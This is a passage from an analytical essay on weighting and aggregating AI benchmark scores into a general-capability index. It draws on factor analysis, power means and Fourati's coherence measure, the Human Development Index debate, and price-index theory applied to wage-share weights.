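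Gringras and Salahshoor also used the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index as a check. When they kept only papers whose models that index covers, the share of abstracts that generalise to "AI" as a whole still rose significantly from year to year. That finding concerns the wording of abstracts and doesn't depend on the distances between models. Those distances can differ between the ECI and the Artificial Analysis index, as they do in the scores for September 2026. The ECI figures come from Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and the others come from Artificial Analysis.

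| September 2026 | ECI | Artificial Analysis index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 53 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 53 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 162 | 47 |

A paper that tested Fable 5.1 that month would have been using a model two points behind the best of these models on ECI and level with it on the other index. On ECI, Fable 5.1 is halfway between the other two.

Economists face the problem when they adjust prices for quality. To measure how fast AI is getting cheaper, Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, needed a single capability number for each of 782 models and estimated it from 4,605 scores on 64 benchmarks. The model is

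ln(s / (1 − s)) = a(θ − d) + error

where s is the score, θ the model's capability, and a and d the benchmark's slope and difficulty. Ten older benchmarks serve as anchors that connect earlier models with later ones. For six of the nine anchors that Zhu could test, the relation between score and capability changed with the model's year of release. This could be a sign that answers had leaked into training data.

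Removing those six anchors hardly changed the ranking of models (the rank correlation between the two versions was 0.998). But when Zhu treated the capability estimates as exact, the annual fall in the quality-adjusted price per token shrank from 59% to 32%. The method Zhu had chosen in advance, which allows for error in the estimates, gave 40% with the anchors and 29% without them, a difference small enough to be chance. The calculation depends on how much list prices rise with each unit of capability. With the estimates treated as exact, removing the anchors roughly halved that increase because it changed the distances between models on the scale. A threshold for general capability is a point on such a scale, so a similar change could alter which models pass, even if everyone agrees on the ranking.

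GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, the two benchmarks in Zhu's collection built to measure paid work, had scores for only 11 and 12 models. This gave them little influence on the capability number, regardless of their value as tests.

### One factor or several

*One Capability or Many?* tested whether a single number is enough to summarize scores on benchmarks of economic value. Zhu took a snapshot of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard on 6 July 2026, with 548 configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting. Of these, 421 had enough scores to keep, but only 96 had scores on all twelve benchmarks, as the main tests required. Four of the benchmarks measured economic value: GDPval, Terminal-Bench v2.1 (work on a computer's command line), τ³-Banking and τ²-Bench (customer service using software tools). The other eight covered academic knowledge, scientific coding, long documents and following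 instructions.

In the structural test, Zhu checked whether the economic benchmarks had a factor of their own. He kept a factor only if its λ was larger than random numbers would usually produce in a table of the same size.

| | Observed λ | Needed to beat chance |
|---|---|---|
| First factor | 9.53 | 1.79 |
| Second factor | 0.91 | 1.57 |

Only the first one passed, both before and after Zhu removed the trend with release date. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, all four economic benchmarks loaded mainly on the same one. But AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that penalises made-up answers, also loaded mainly on that factor, so it is hard to call the factor economic.

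The predictive test, by contrast, favored three factors over a single average. Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven, using either their plain average or three factors. The average explained 77.1% of the variance and the three factors explained 80.8%. Using three factors reduced squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), so the other benchmarks contained useful information that their average left out.

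The two tests disagree mainly because, with only 96 configurations, a slightly better prediction is easier to detect than a second factor, which has to account for a lot of shared variation before it stands out from chance. There is probably a second dimension, but a small one. Three factors improved predictions of the other eight benchmarks by even more, 0.048 on average, so it isn't specific to economic benchmarks. The improvement also depended on the method, since three factors did worse than the average with decision trees, which predicted less well overall.

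Estimated weights do not always beat simple ones. The first factor by itself explained only 11% of the variance in the hidden benchmarks, far less than the plain average did. Zhu notes that these data only weakly determine the direction of that factor. When all the benchmarks are so closely correlated, many different weightings fit almost equally well.

Earlier studies that Zhu cites found one, three and eight factors, depending partly on the rule for deciding how many to keep.

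### What the pattern leaves out

These methods use only differences between systems, so a skill that no system has contributes nothing. If every AI in the invented economy scored 0.1 in trades and transport, that group would have no variance and no correlation with the others, and the evaluator would have to drop it. With the other correlations unchanged, the remaining groups would get 25% each and the index would be 57.5%, the same result as ruling physical work out of scope. Item response theory has a similar problem. If every model scores zero on a benchmark, the calculation can fit those scores by setting the benchmark's difficulty very high, without lowering any model's capability.

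This is reasonable for ranking, because a test that every model fails can't show which model is better. Epoch presents ECI as something like an IQ score, a measure of broad ability for comparing models, rather than as a share of human work. But someone judging whether an AI is generally capable should care most about the skills that all AIs lack. Even when a first model acquires one of these skills, the skill gets a low weight if that model is otherwise ordinary, because it correlates weakly with the other skills.

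The choice of benchmarks also changes the common factor. Suppose an evaluator starts with one software benchmark and one care benchmark, then adds more software benchmarks. The software benchmarks correlate at 0.9 with each other and at 0.5 with the care benchmark. The AI scores 0.9 on each software benchmark and 0.3 on the care benchmark.

| Software benchmarks | Weight of care, equal weights (%) | Weight of care, principal component (%) | Index, principal component (%) |
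|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 60.0 |
| 2 | 33.3 | 28.0 | 73.2 |
| 4 | 20.0 | 14.2 | 81.5 |
| 8 | 11.1 | 7.0 | 85.8 |

Near-duplicate benchmarks distort a plain average too, but principal components amplify the distortion, because each new software benchmark also increases the weight of the others it correlates with. In Epoch's data, the mix of benchmarks can decide which model leads. Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the general index in September, but Lee reports that Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on software engineering alone.

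Epoch responds partly by aiming for variety in its benchmarks and partly by publishing separate indexes for mathematics, software and cybersecurity. At launch it also planned to let users choose their own set of benchmarks. That would help show how much the choice matters, but users who pick the benchmarks are choosing weights again. *Epoch AI*, an online profile of the organisation, says that Anthropic has adapted the method to hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Anthropic's scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones.

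Defenders can also point out that a plain average of other benchmarks explained 77% of the variance in economic ones. A general index does therefore measure something relevant to work, at least to work like that in the benchmarks. But skills can improve together without being the same skill. Children's shoe sizes predict their vocabularies because both increase with age, but a child's shoe size doesn't show that the child can read. In Zhu's data, release date accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor. Newer models tend to be better at most things that developers work on, so good predictions across those things don't show that a model can do work nobody has tested.

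### Stated weight and actual influence

Even when people choose the weights themselves, the weights may not describe what drives the results. Paolo Paruolo, Michaela Saisana and Andrea Saltelli examined six composite indices in *Ratings and Rankings: Voodoo or Science?* (2013), including the Human Development Index and two university league tables. They measured a component's influence by how much of the variation in the index one could predict from that component alone:

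influence of i = Var(E[I | sᵢ]) / Var(I)

Here E[I | sᵢ] is the average index among systems with a given score on component i. In many cases, a component's influence differed greatly from what the stated weights implied.

The rival AIs in the invented economy show why. The weights are labour shares, and the standard deviations below are the ones used earlier to put scores on a common scale. If scores in different groups are independent, a group's influence is its squared weight times its variance, divided by the sum of these products across all groups.

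| | Stated weight (%) | Standard deviation of scores | Influence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 10 | 0.10 | 2.5 |
| Office administration | 30 | 0.20 | 88.8 |
| Management and law | 10 | 0.10 | 2.5 |
| Care and teaching | 25 | 0.05 | 3.9 |
| Trades and transport | 25 | 0.04 | 2.5 |

Office administration has less than a third of the weight but determines nearly all of the ranking, because the AIs differ most there. Even a component with no weight can have a high influence by this measure if its scores rise and fall with those of the others. Paruolo and colleagues found that, because of such correlations, there is often no set of non-negative weights that gives each component its intended influence.

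An evaluator who wants to rank AIs should check these figures before calling any component important. The stated weight is still the right figure for a verdict on whether an AI is generally capable. For example, trades and transport accounts for only 2.5% of the differences between the AIs, but mastering it would raise an AI's labour-share index from 44.0% to 66.5%.

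## Deciding how far strengths may offset weaknesses

Nearly every index so far for the invented economy has been a weighted arithmetic mean. With equal weights, a ten-point gain in software raises the index as much as a ten-point gain in trades and transport, although the AI already does nine tenths of the work in software and only a tenth in trades and transport. Compensability is the degree to which a high score on one component can make up for a low score on another, and it is high for the arithmetic mean.

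A family of formulas called power means lets an evaluator choose how much to allow. With weights wᵢ, scores sᵢ and an exponent p, the index is

M_p = (Σ wᵢsᵢᵖ)^(1/p)

At p = 1 the index is the arithmetic mean. At p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which averages the reciprocals of the scores and then takes the reciprocal of the result. The formula is undefined at p = 0, but as p approaches 0 the index approaches the geometric mean, which is the product of the scores, each raised to the power of its weight. As p falls towards minus infinity, the index approaches the lowest score. Unless all the scores are equal, a lower p gives a lower index.

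With the five groups weighted equally, the same AI gets these results:

| Index (%) | Now | If software rises from 0.9 to 1.0 | If trades and transport rises from 0.1 to 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (p = 1) | 48.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Geometric (p = 0) | 37.6 | 38.4 | 43.2 |
| Harmonic (p = −1) | 27.2 | 27.4 | 37.4 |
| Lowest score | 10.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |

A small gain on component i raises the index by the gain times wᵢ(M_p/sᵢ)^(1−p). At p = 1, this multiplier is the weight wᵢ. The software score is nine times the trades and transport score, so at p = 0 a point in trades and transport is worth nine points in software, and at p = −1 it is worth 81. Choosing an exponent is therefore another way of choosing weights, except that these weights change with the AI's scores.

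The exponent can also change the verdict:

| Index (%) | By task count | By labour share | By wage share | Groups equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 61.5 | 44.0 | 50.9 | 48.0 |
| Geometric | 51.6 | 33.8 | 40.2 | 37.6 |
| Harmonic | 38.4 | 24.3 | 29.0 | 27.2 |

With a threshold of one half, the wage-share verdict doesn't survive even a slight move away from the arithmetic mean, since p = 0.9 already gives 49.9%. The task-count verdict survives the geometric mean but not the harmonic one. (With a threshold of 100%, as for Hendrycks and colleagues, the exponent matters no more than the weights do.)

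### GPT-5 with less compensation

Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts, but their AGI score simply adds up the ten domains. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objected that a system could score well this way while lacking an essential faculty altogether, and recalculated the totals with lower exponents:

| Index (%) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
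|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (p = 1) | 27 | 58 |
| p = 0.5 | 16 | 50 |
| Geometric (p = 0) | 0 | 16 |
| p = −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmonic (p = −1) | 0 | 0 |
| Average over p | 7 | 24 |

The last row shows the measure Fourati recommends, the average of the index over all exponents from −1 to 1. It avoids picking a single exponent, but someone still has to pick the range. Averaging from 0 to 1 instead would give GPT-5 about 46%, because the negative exponents contribute almost nothing.

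(Fourati used a version of the source paper that gave GPT-5 58%. The later version gives 57%, which changes the figures below by about a point at most.)

The 16% needs a closer look. GPT-5 scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to retain new information, so its geometric mean should be 0%. To prevent this, Fourati replaces any zero with a small positive number, a floor of one millionth of the full score. Other floors give quite different results:

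| Floor in place of zero | Geometric mean (%) | Average over p (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One millionth of full score | 16 | 24 |
| 0.1% of full score | 31 | 29 |
| 1% of full score | 39 | 36 |

Fourati suggests thinking of the floor as the smallest competence a test can detect. Detecting a competence of one millionth would take about a million questions, and the tests behind these domain scores are much less precise than that. A floor of 1%, or one right answer in a hundred, would be easier to defend. The paper is also inconsistent about the floor. Its main formula uses scores from 0 to 100 with a floor of 0.000001, which would give a geometric mean of 10%. The published 16% matches the appendix, where scores run from 0 to 1.

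The floor also affects Fourati's example of a possible successor to GPT-5, identical except that its memory storage score is 30%. The change raises the arithmetic mean by only three points, to 61%, but raises the geometric mean from 16% to 55%. Fourati takes such jumps as a sign that modest improvements in the weakest faculties bring disproportionately large benefits. But about 24 of the roughly 39 points come from raising the memory storage score from the floor to 1%, a change users would not notice.

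Fourati argues that even 24% is an upper bound, because the domain scores are arithmetic averages of narrower skills. For example, GPT-5's 70% for on-the-spot reasoning falls to 19% as a weighted geometric mean, mostly because the model scores zero on adapting to unstated rules, a skill with a tenth of the domain's weight. With a floor of 1%, the result would be 48%. GPT-4's general knowledge score drops from 80% to 6.3% in the same way, although the model has full marks in four of the five subjects. Dividing abilities more finely is likely to produce more zeros, so a geometric mean makes the index sensitive to how the evaluator divides them.

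Fourati is right that GPT-5's abilities were very uneven, and any exponent below 1 will give it less than 58%. How much less depends largely on a number that no test result supports. An evaluator who thinks a system without long-term memory can't be generally intelligent could state that as a separate rule, such as a minimum score in every domain. That would be clearer than an index of 16% or 24%, which looks like a measurement of how much general intelligence the system has.

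### Seventeen benchmarks without a zero

Fourati's second test avoids the problem of zeros. It uses 17 benchmarks from Google DeepMind's 2025 evaluation of Gemini 3 Pro, covering mathematics, coding, video, factual knowledge and other subjects, and the lowest score is 0.5%. Fourati reports that Gemini 3 Pro did best at every exponent and averaged 67% over the range. The listed scores give these means:

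| Index (%) | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.9 | 67.3 | 61.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 58.2 | 39.7 | 10.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.5 | 42.3 | 16.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.2 | 36.2 | 6.7 |

The last three models are within about three points of each other on the arithmetic mean, but their harmonic means differ by a factor of up to 2.5. Gemini 3 Pro's lead is also much larger at lower exponents because it has no very low scores.

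GPT-5.1 is ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the arithmetic mean but behind it on the other two. On the geometric mean, the reversal comes from a single benchmark, ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can find things on a computer screen. GPT-5.1 scored 3.5% on it and Sonnet scored 36.2%. Without that benchmark, GPT-5.1 has the higher geometric mean, at 46.2% to Sonnet's 42.7%. A developer who wants an AI to operate office software might welcome an index that reacts so strongly to this weakness.

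The effect of MathArena Apex, a set of very difficult contest problems, on the harmonic mean is harder to defend. GPT-5.1 solved 1.0% of the problems and Sonnet 1.6%, and this 0.6-point gap is enough to keep Sonnet ahead even without ScreenSpot-Pro. Most educated adults would presumably solve none of them, and nobody would conclude that those adults lack an essential ability. A low exponent penalises a low score as if an ability were missing, but a score can also be low because the test is hard. An evaluator who wants to penalise gaps therefore has to compare the scores with a human standard first.

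### Agreement with ARC-AGI-2

Fourati also supports the average over p by noting that it is closer than the arithmetic mean to models' scores on difficult reasoning tests. Two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18% and 10% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles. Those scores are much closer to GPT-5's average over p (24%) than to its arithmetic mean (58%). GPT-4 scored about 6% on another test, BIG-Bench Extra Hard, and its average over p is 7%.

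The agreement rests on only two models, and GPT-5's figure would be 36% with a floor of 1%. The agreement also disappears in Fourati's second test. Gemini 3 Pro scored 31.1% on ARC-AGI-2, but its average over p is 67%, and even its harmonic mean is about twice its ARC-AGI-2 score.

There is also no obvious reason why an index of ten abilities should match the score on one kind of puzzle. Those scores have since risen fast. ARC Prize, which runs the tests, reviewed the 2025 competition and gave 37.6% as the best verified result for a commercial model. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an entry by Yi-Chia Chen won the 2026 competition with 91.25%. If ARC-AGI-2 were a good check on an index of general intelligence, this program, built for a puzzle competition, would be close to generally intelligent.

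### Bottlenecks inside a job

The better argument for a low exponent is that some abilities are useless without others. Fourati points out that reasoning depends on working memory and that the weakest part of a complex machine often limits the whole. In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) give the workplace example of a driver who has excellent spatial reasoning but has never learned to operate a car. They also describe a person who compensates for forgetting appointments by planning carefully. How far one ability can replace another depends on the task, so no single exponent will be right for every task.

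A power mean may not describe a bottleneck well. Suppose a job has five steps, the AI gets each one right 90% of the time, and a mistake at any step ruins the result. If the mistakes are independent, the AI completes 0.9⁵, or 59%, of these jobs. But the power mean of the five scores is 90% whatever the exponent, because the scores are all equal. The only reliable way to find out how often the AI completes the whole job is to test it on the whole job.

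If a test's tasks already require several abilities at once, there is less reason to penalise unevenness again when combining the scores. The Remote Labor Index counts a freelance project only if a client would accept the finished work, so a model that fails at one essential step already gets nothing for that project. The domain scores of Hendrycks and colleagues also include some bottlenecks, since understanding a film takes hearing, vision and working memory together. GPT-5 nevertheless got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing with no long-term memory storage. Its lack of storage evidently didn't limit those abilities on such short tests, though it might on a project lasting several weeks.

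The case for a low exponent is even weaker when combining scores across different jobs. If an AI can write software but can't drive a lorry, people can go on driving lorries while it writes software. Unlike the labour-share index of 44.0%, the corresponding geometric mean, 33.8%, isn't the share of anything. For a claim about how much work AI can do, the arithmetic mean is the right rule, provided that the scores come from complete pieces of work. But for a claim that AI could run the whole economy without people, the weakest group matters most, because no people would be available to do its work.

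### Tools and teams

Tools can also make up for a missing ability. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard testing software, which let it carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. Its score rose to 99.9% when the software preserved its reasoning between requests. With Astra's reasoning effort set to "none", the difference was larger, 35.2% against 96.7%. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had improved similarly. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes that improvement to retaining the model's reasoning and compressing long histories.

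Hendrycks and colleagues would be wary of concluding much from Astra's result. They call such workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they can create a false impression of generality. Their main example is a model that keeps everything in a very long working text because it can't store new memories. They consider this inefficient and say it fails when a task needs days or weeks of accumulated context. The ARC-AGI-3 puzzles are far more limited than such tasks, so Astra's result doesn't show whether a workaround would succeed on them.

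The disagreement is partly about what the index is for. Someone asking whether a model has a mind like an educated adult's has good reason not to count an external notebook as memory. An employer will care only whether the work gets done, at what cost and how reliably. ARC Prize now publishes both results because it thinks they answer separate questions, and it expects a future AGI to succeed with the standard software too. Reynolds treats a base model, a tool-using application and human-reviewed work as three different things, so evidence about one doesn't automatically apply to another. An evaluator should therefore decide which of them to test before choosing an exponent. In the GPT-5 example, an external memory good enough for a storage score of 30% would raise the geometric mean from 16% to 55%, more than most disputed changes to the exponent would.

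Several AIs can also divide the work. Suppose one scores 90% in three of five equally weighted groups and 10% in the other two, and a second AI has the opposite strengths. Their geometric means are 37.4% and 24.1%. If each task goes to whichever AI is better at it, the pair scores 90%. This assumes that a person or program can identify the better AI for each task and that handing work over adds no overhead.

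*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) combines ten measures, including memory, planning and physical skill, in a weighted geometric mean to penalise lopsided systems. But Chojecki also expects large groups of cooperating agents to get further than any single agent. These positions are compatible if the scale scores the group as a whole, but scoring each agent separately will penalise the specialists that might make up such a group.

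### Matching abilities to workplace activities

Prunty and colleagues tried to weight each ability by how much it matters in people's jobs. They estimated the abilities of six AI systems from Google and OpenAI using 19,535 benchmark questions, each labelled with the abilities it requires and how much of each. They also had 410 employees choose the five most important activities in their jobs and divide 100 points among the five abilities that mattered most for each activity. A system's suitability for an activity is a power mean of its abilities, weighted by those points.

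The researchers used p = 0 and then checked other exponents. On average, nearly 12 of the 15 pairs of systems kept the same order. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first in 17 of the 18 activities at every exponent they tried. The exception was administrative work, where it lost its lead at p = 2. So the exponent usually doesn't matter much when choosing among these six systems, mainly because they had similar strengths and weaknesses and Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at planning and integrating information, which nearly every activity requires.

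The verdict on whether a system is generally capable can still change when the ranking is stable, though. Prunty and colleagues say explicitly that their suitability scores are comparative and don't give the probability that a system will succeed at a task.

Their exponent also can't be compared directly with Fourati's, because the scores are on different scales. They measure abilities on a scale where each step up in difficulty multiplies the required ability by about 2.7, and a geometric mean on that scale (p = 0) is the same as an arithmetic mean of the logarithms. In logarithms, the six systems averaged 5.59 for factual memory and 0.29 for object permanence (keeping track of things that are out of sight). With equal weights, this pair counts the same as two abilities at 2.94. A point gained in one ability therefore fully offsets a point lost in the other, even though p = 0. An exponent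 means little unless the evaluator also says how the scores were made.

The employees' weights may also hide bottlenecks, because an ability that every human applicant has can be essential to a job and still get almost no weight when people list what matters. The employees seldom chose object permanence, plausibly because people have it without thinking about it, but it was the six AI systems' weakest ability. If an ability has a weight of 1% and a score one hundredth of each of the others, the weakness lowers the geometric mean by only 4.5% but the harmonic mean by about 50%.

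Prunty and colleagues also had to assume how abilities combine when a system answers a benchmark question. They chose a rule between averaging the abilities and taking the weakest one, because it best recovered the abilities of simulated systems. The simulations used the same rule to generate the answers, so they can't show whether abilities combine that way in real tasks. The researchers leave that question for future work. Until someone tests it, choosing an exponent for a given kind of work is mostly a matter of judgement.

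### When the Human Development Index changed its mean

The best-known precedent is the Human Development Index, which the United Nations Development Programme publishes to compare countries on life expectancy, schooling and income. It converts each of these to a score between 0 and 1. Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, sets out the formula used before 2010 and the one that replaced it:

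old index = (life + schooling + income) / 3

new index = (life × schooling × income)^(1/3)

The new formula for the Human Development Index was meant to stop treating health, education and income as perfect substitutes, so that a country could no longer fully offset poor health with high income. The economist Martin Ravallion objected to the trade-offs it created. Under the old formula, an extra 0.01 on the life expectancy score raised every country's index by the same amount. The gain is now proportional to the country's index divided by its life expectancy score, so a country with a very low income gets less credit for improving its people's health than an otherwise similar richer country.

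Ravallion, in *How can Zimbabwe avoid having the world's worst Human Development Index?*, worked out what this meant for the country at the bottom of the 2010 table. Zimbabwe's index was 0.14, and the next lowest, the Democratic Republic of the Congo's, was 0.24. To catch up by improving only one measure, Zimbabwe would have needed to raise life expectancy from 47 to 154 years, or schooling from 8.2 to 41 years. But raising only income to $240 a person, about halfway between the two countries' incomes, would have been enough.

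This happened because Zimbabwe's income was very close to the lower bound, the amount that counts as zero. Its tiny income score pulled down the whole index and made small gains in income look enormously valuable. Ravallion thought the bound was probably too high. He also doubted that the index's publishers, who had long argued against judging development by economic growth alone, meant to suggest that little besides raising income would help Zimbabwe.

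An index that includes both income and life expectancy implies a price for a year of life, which is the extra income needed to keep the index unchanged if people lived a year less. VoxEU's *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* observes that the official reports had never discussed these prices explicitly, and that the 2010 changes lowered the already low value the index placed on a year of life in poor countries. Ravallion (2012), in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, adds that the new index valued extra schooling at many times its economic return.

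The change also affected how countries compared. *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010), from New York University's Development Research Institute (DRI), applied the new mean to the same data to isolate its effect. Countries with a low index dropped considerably, and a disproportionate number of them were in sub-Saharan Africa. In DRI's *What the New HDI tells us about Africa*, a defender of the index disputed the charge that its design was biased against the continent. The change was meant to penalise very low scores, so a lower figure isn't in itself evidence of bias.

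*The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution* found that Ravallion's preferred alternative gave more sensible trade-offs than the official index but less sensible rankings of countries. An evaluator choosing an exponent for AI should check both, because a formula can rank systems plausibly while implying unacceptable trade-offs between abilities.

GPT-5's geometric mean has the same problem as Zimbabwe's index, but to a greater degree. With Fourati's floor, which replaces the zero for memory storage with one millionth, perfect scores in the nine other domains would raise the mean from 16% to only 25%. Raising memory storage alone from zero to 1% would raise the mean to 39%.

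## Updating the weights as AI changes what work is worth

Every wage-share figure so far has used pay from a single date, but pay changes over time, and AI may change it a lot. Suppose AI makes software and office work cheap in the invented economy. Employers then spend less on the people who do that work and a little more on everyone else, while the AI's scores stay the same.

| Kind of work | AI's score | Old wage bill ($1,000) | New wage bill ($1,000) | Old weight (%) | New weight (%) |
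|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.9 | 1,800 | 600 | 25.7 | 10 |
| Office administration | 0.7 | 1,200 | 600 | 17.1 | 10 |
| Management and law | 0.4 | 1,500 | 1,800 | 21.4 | 30 |
| Care and teaching | 0.3 | 1,250 | 1,500 | 17.9 | 25 |
| Trades and transport | 0.1 | 1,250 | 1,500 | 17.9 | 25 |
| Capability index (%) | | | | 50.9 | 38.0 |

The AI can do most work according to the old weights but not the new ones, even though all that has happened is that employers started using it. Further progress on the same work would barely raise its index under the new weights. If the AI became perfect at software and office administration, its index would be 58.6% with the old weights and 42.0% with the new ones, still below its original index.

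Labour-share weights may have the same problem, depending on whether the wage bills changed because of pay or the number of jobs. If all 100 workers keep their jobs and only their pay changes (software workers now earn $60,000, for example), the labour-share index stays at 44.0%. If pay stays the same and the number of jobs changes, the workforce shrinks to about 90, with about three software workers left, and the index falls to 33.5%.

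So an evaluator has to choose both a type of weight and a date for the weights. Price statisticians have argued over the choice of date since the nineteenth century.

### Last year's basket or this year's

A consumer price index measures how much more a basket of goods costs than it did at an earlier date. The standard guide to the theory is the IMF's *Consumer Price Index Manual* (2025), which the International Monetary Fund (IMF) produced with the World Bank, the International Labour Organization and three other bodies. The difficulty is that people change what they buy, so there are two baskets to choose from. If p₀ and q₀ are the price and quantity of each good at the earlier date, and p₁ and q₁ are those at the later date, the three best-known formulas are:

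Laspeyres index = Σ p₁q₀ / Σ p₀q₀

Paasche index = Σ p₁q₁ / Σ p₀q₁

Fisher index = √(Laspeyres × Paasche)

The Laspeyres index compares the cost of the old basket at the two dates, and the Paasche index does the same for the new basket. The Fisher index is their geometric mean.

Suppose a household buys 10 kilos of beef and 10 of chicken, both at $10 a kilo. Beef then doubles in price, and the household switches to 5 kilos of beef and 15 of chicken. The cost of the old basket has risen from $200 to $300, so the Laspeyres index shows a rise of 50%. The new basket costs $250 and would have cost $200 before, so the Paasche index shows a rise of 25%. The Fisher index shows a rise of 36.9%.

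Both indices are also weighted means of the price changes. The Laspeyres index is an arithmetic mean weighted by the old shares of spending: ½ × 2 + ½ × 1 = 1.5. The Paasche index is a harmonic mean weighted by the new shares, 40% for beef and 60% for chicken: 1 / (0.4/2 + 0.6/1) = 1.25.

The Laspeyres and Paasche indexes differ because the household buys less of what has become more expensive. Erwin Diewert's *The Economic Approach to Index Number Theory* (2021) explains which one is higher, using an idea that the Russian economist Konüs published in 1924. A true cost-of-living index compares the least a household must spend at each date to reach the same standard of living. Buying the old basket at the new prices would keep the household as well off as before, but a household willing to switch goods can do that for less, so the Laspeyres index is usually too high. The Paasche index is usually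 too low because, at the old prices, the household could have reached the new standard of living for less by buying more beef.

Konüs also proved that for some standard of living between the old and the new, the true index lies between Laspeyres and Paasche. That is a good reason to average the two indexes, but it doesn't show that the average will be accurate.

Diewert (1976), in *Exact and superlative index numbers*, gave a stronger reason. An index is exact for a given set of preferences if it equals the true cost-of-living index for anyone who has them. The Laspeyres index is exact for people who never substitute one good for another. Diewert called an index "superlative" if it is exact for a family of preferences flexible enough to approximate any smooth pattern of substitution around a given point. With a superlative index, statisticians can allow for substitution using only prices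 and quantities, without estimating how willing people are to switch.

The Walsh and Törnqvist indexes are superlative, like the Fisher index. The Walsh index uses a basket containing the geometric mean of the old and new quantities of each good. The Törnqvist index is a geometric mean of the price changes, weighted by the average of the old and new spending shares. Both give 36.6% for the beef and chicken, close to Fisher's 36.9%. According to the IMF's *Introduction* to the theory, the three formulas usually give similar results unless prices and quantities swing severely or some prices are missing. The simplest version of the theory assumes that households buy goods in the same proportions however well off they are, which the IMF acknowledges the evidence doesn't support.

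### Updating every period

Baskets go out of date, so statisticians often compare each period only with the one before and multiply the results together. This method, called chaining, keeps the weights recent, but the index can drift if purchases swing up and down.

Suppose a household buys ten packs of detergent and ten loaves of bread one month, at $10 each. Detergent then goes on sale at $5, and the household buys 30 packs. The price returns to $10 the next month, and the household buys only two packs because its cupboard is full. Both prices are back where they started, so a direct comparison of the final month with the first shows no inflation. But the chained Fisher index falls 31.5% during the sale and rises 32.1% after it, which leaves it 9.5% too low. A chained Laspeyres index ends 20% too high and a chained Paasche index 32% too low.

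Diewert (2021), in *The Chain Drift Problem and Multilateral Indexes*, warns that chained indices built from shops' scanner data can drift, showing trends too large to be credible, and suggests formulas that compare many periods at once. But *"Chain drift" in the Chained Consumer Price Index* (2021), a US Bureau of Labor Statistics study, found only small amounts of drift in the official US chained index from 1999 to 2017.

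The IMF's *Updating the weights and linking series* describes two ways for a statistical office to update its weights when its spending survey is a few years old. The office can keep the old quantities and reprice them, which gives a Lowe index, or keep the old spending shares, which gives a Young index. An evaluator with an old employment survey can likewise multiply the old number of workers by today's wages or keep the old wage shares. In the invented economy, if only pay has changed, repricing gives 38.0% and keeping the old shares gives 50.9%.

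### What carries over to a capability index

These formulas measure a change between two dates, whereas a capability index measures a level at one date, so they can guide the choice of weights only by analogy. By that analogy, the Fisher approach would take the geometric mean of 50.9% and 38.0%, which is 44.0%. (The labour-share index was also 44.0%, by coincidence.) Konüs's argument for averaging doesn't apply here, because a "true" capability need not lie between the two figures. The AI can do 50.9% of the old work by value and 38.0% of the new work, and 44.0% is not its share of either.

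The original two figures measure exactly how much less a bundle of work would cost if the AI did its part for free. The work that employers originally paid for would cost 50.9% less. This calculation is a Laspeyres index in which some prices fall to zero. The work that employers pay for now would cost 38.0% less. The figures differ because the bundles differ, so averaging them doesn't correct an error in either.

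Averaging makes more sense for explaining a change. Suppose the AI becomes perfect at software and office administration while pay shifts, and its index with up-to-date weights falls from 50.9% to 42.0%. The new skills add 7.7 points with the old weights and 4.0 with the new ones, or 5.9 on average. The shift in pay lowers the index by 12.9 points with the old scores and 16.6 with the new ones, or 14.7 on average. Together, these averages account for the 8.9-point fall, apart from rounding. An evaluator who reported only the fall would suggest that the AI had got worse.

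An evaluator could also avoid that impression by chaining, which means starting from 50.9% and adding each year's gains using that year's weights. A change in pay alone would then never move the index. But the total would no longer be a share of any real bundle of work, and it could exceed 100%. Suppose software gets 60% of all pay and care gets 40%, and an AI that could do neither masters software, which adds 60 points. Pay then shifts to 40% for software and 60% for care, and the AI masters care, which adds another 60 points and brings its index to 120%. If it had mastered care before the shift and software after it, its index would be 80%, although it could do all the work.

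### Farm machinery and top hats

OpenAI's charter doesn't specify which date's values determine "economically valuable work". In an online forum exchange about the phrase, one commenter pointed out that more than half of the people in England used to work in agriculture. By the values of that time, farm machinery might outperform people at most economically valuable work. The commenter thought this made no sense, because farm machines don't do half of today's valuable work. The commenter preferred to ask whether AI could do more than half of the valuable work after the economy had adjusted.

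In a hypothetical country, 70 of every 100 workers farmed in 1800 and 2 do today, with farmers earning average pay in both periods. If machinery can do 95% of farm work and nothing else, it can do 66.5% of the country's work when measured with 1800 weights and 1.9% with today's.

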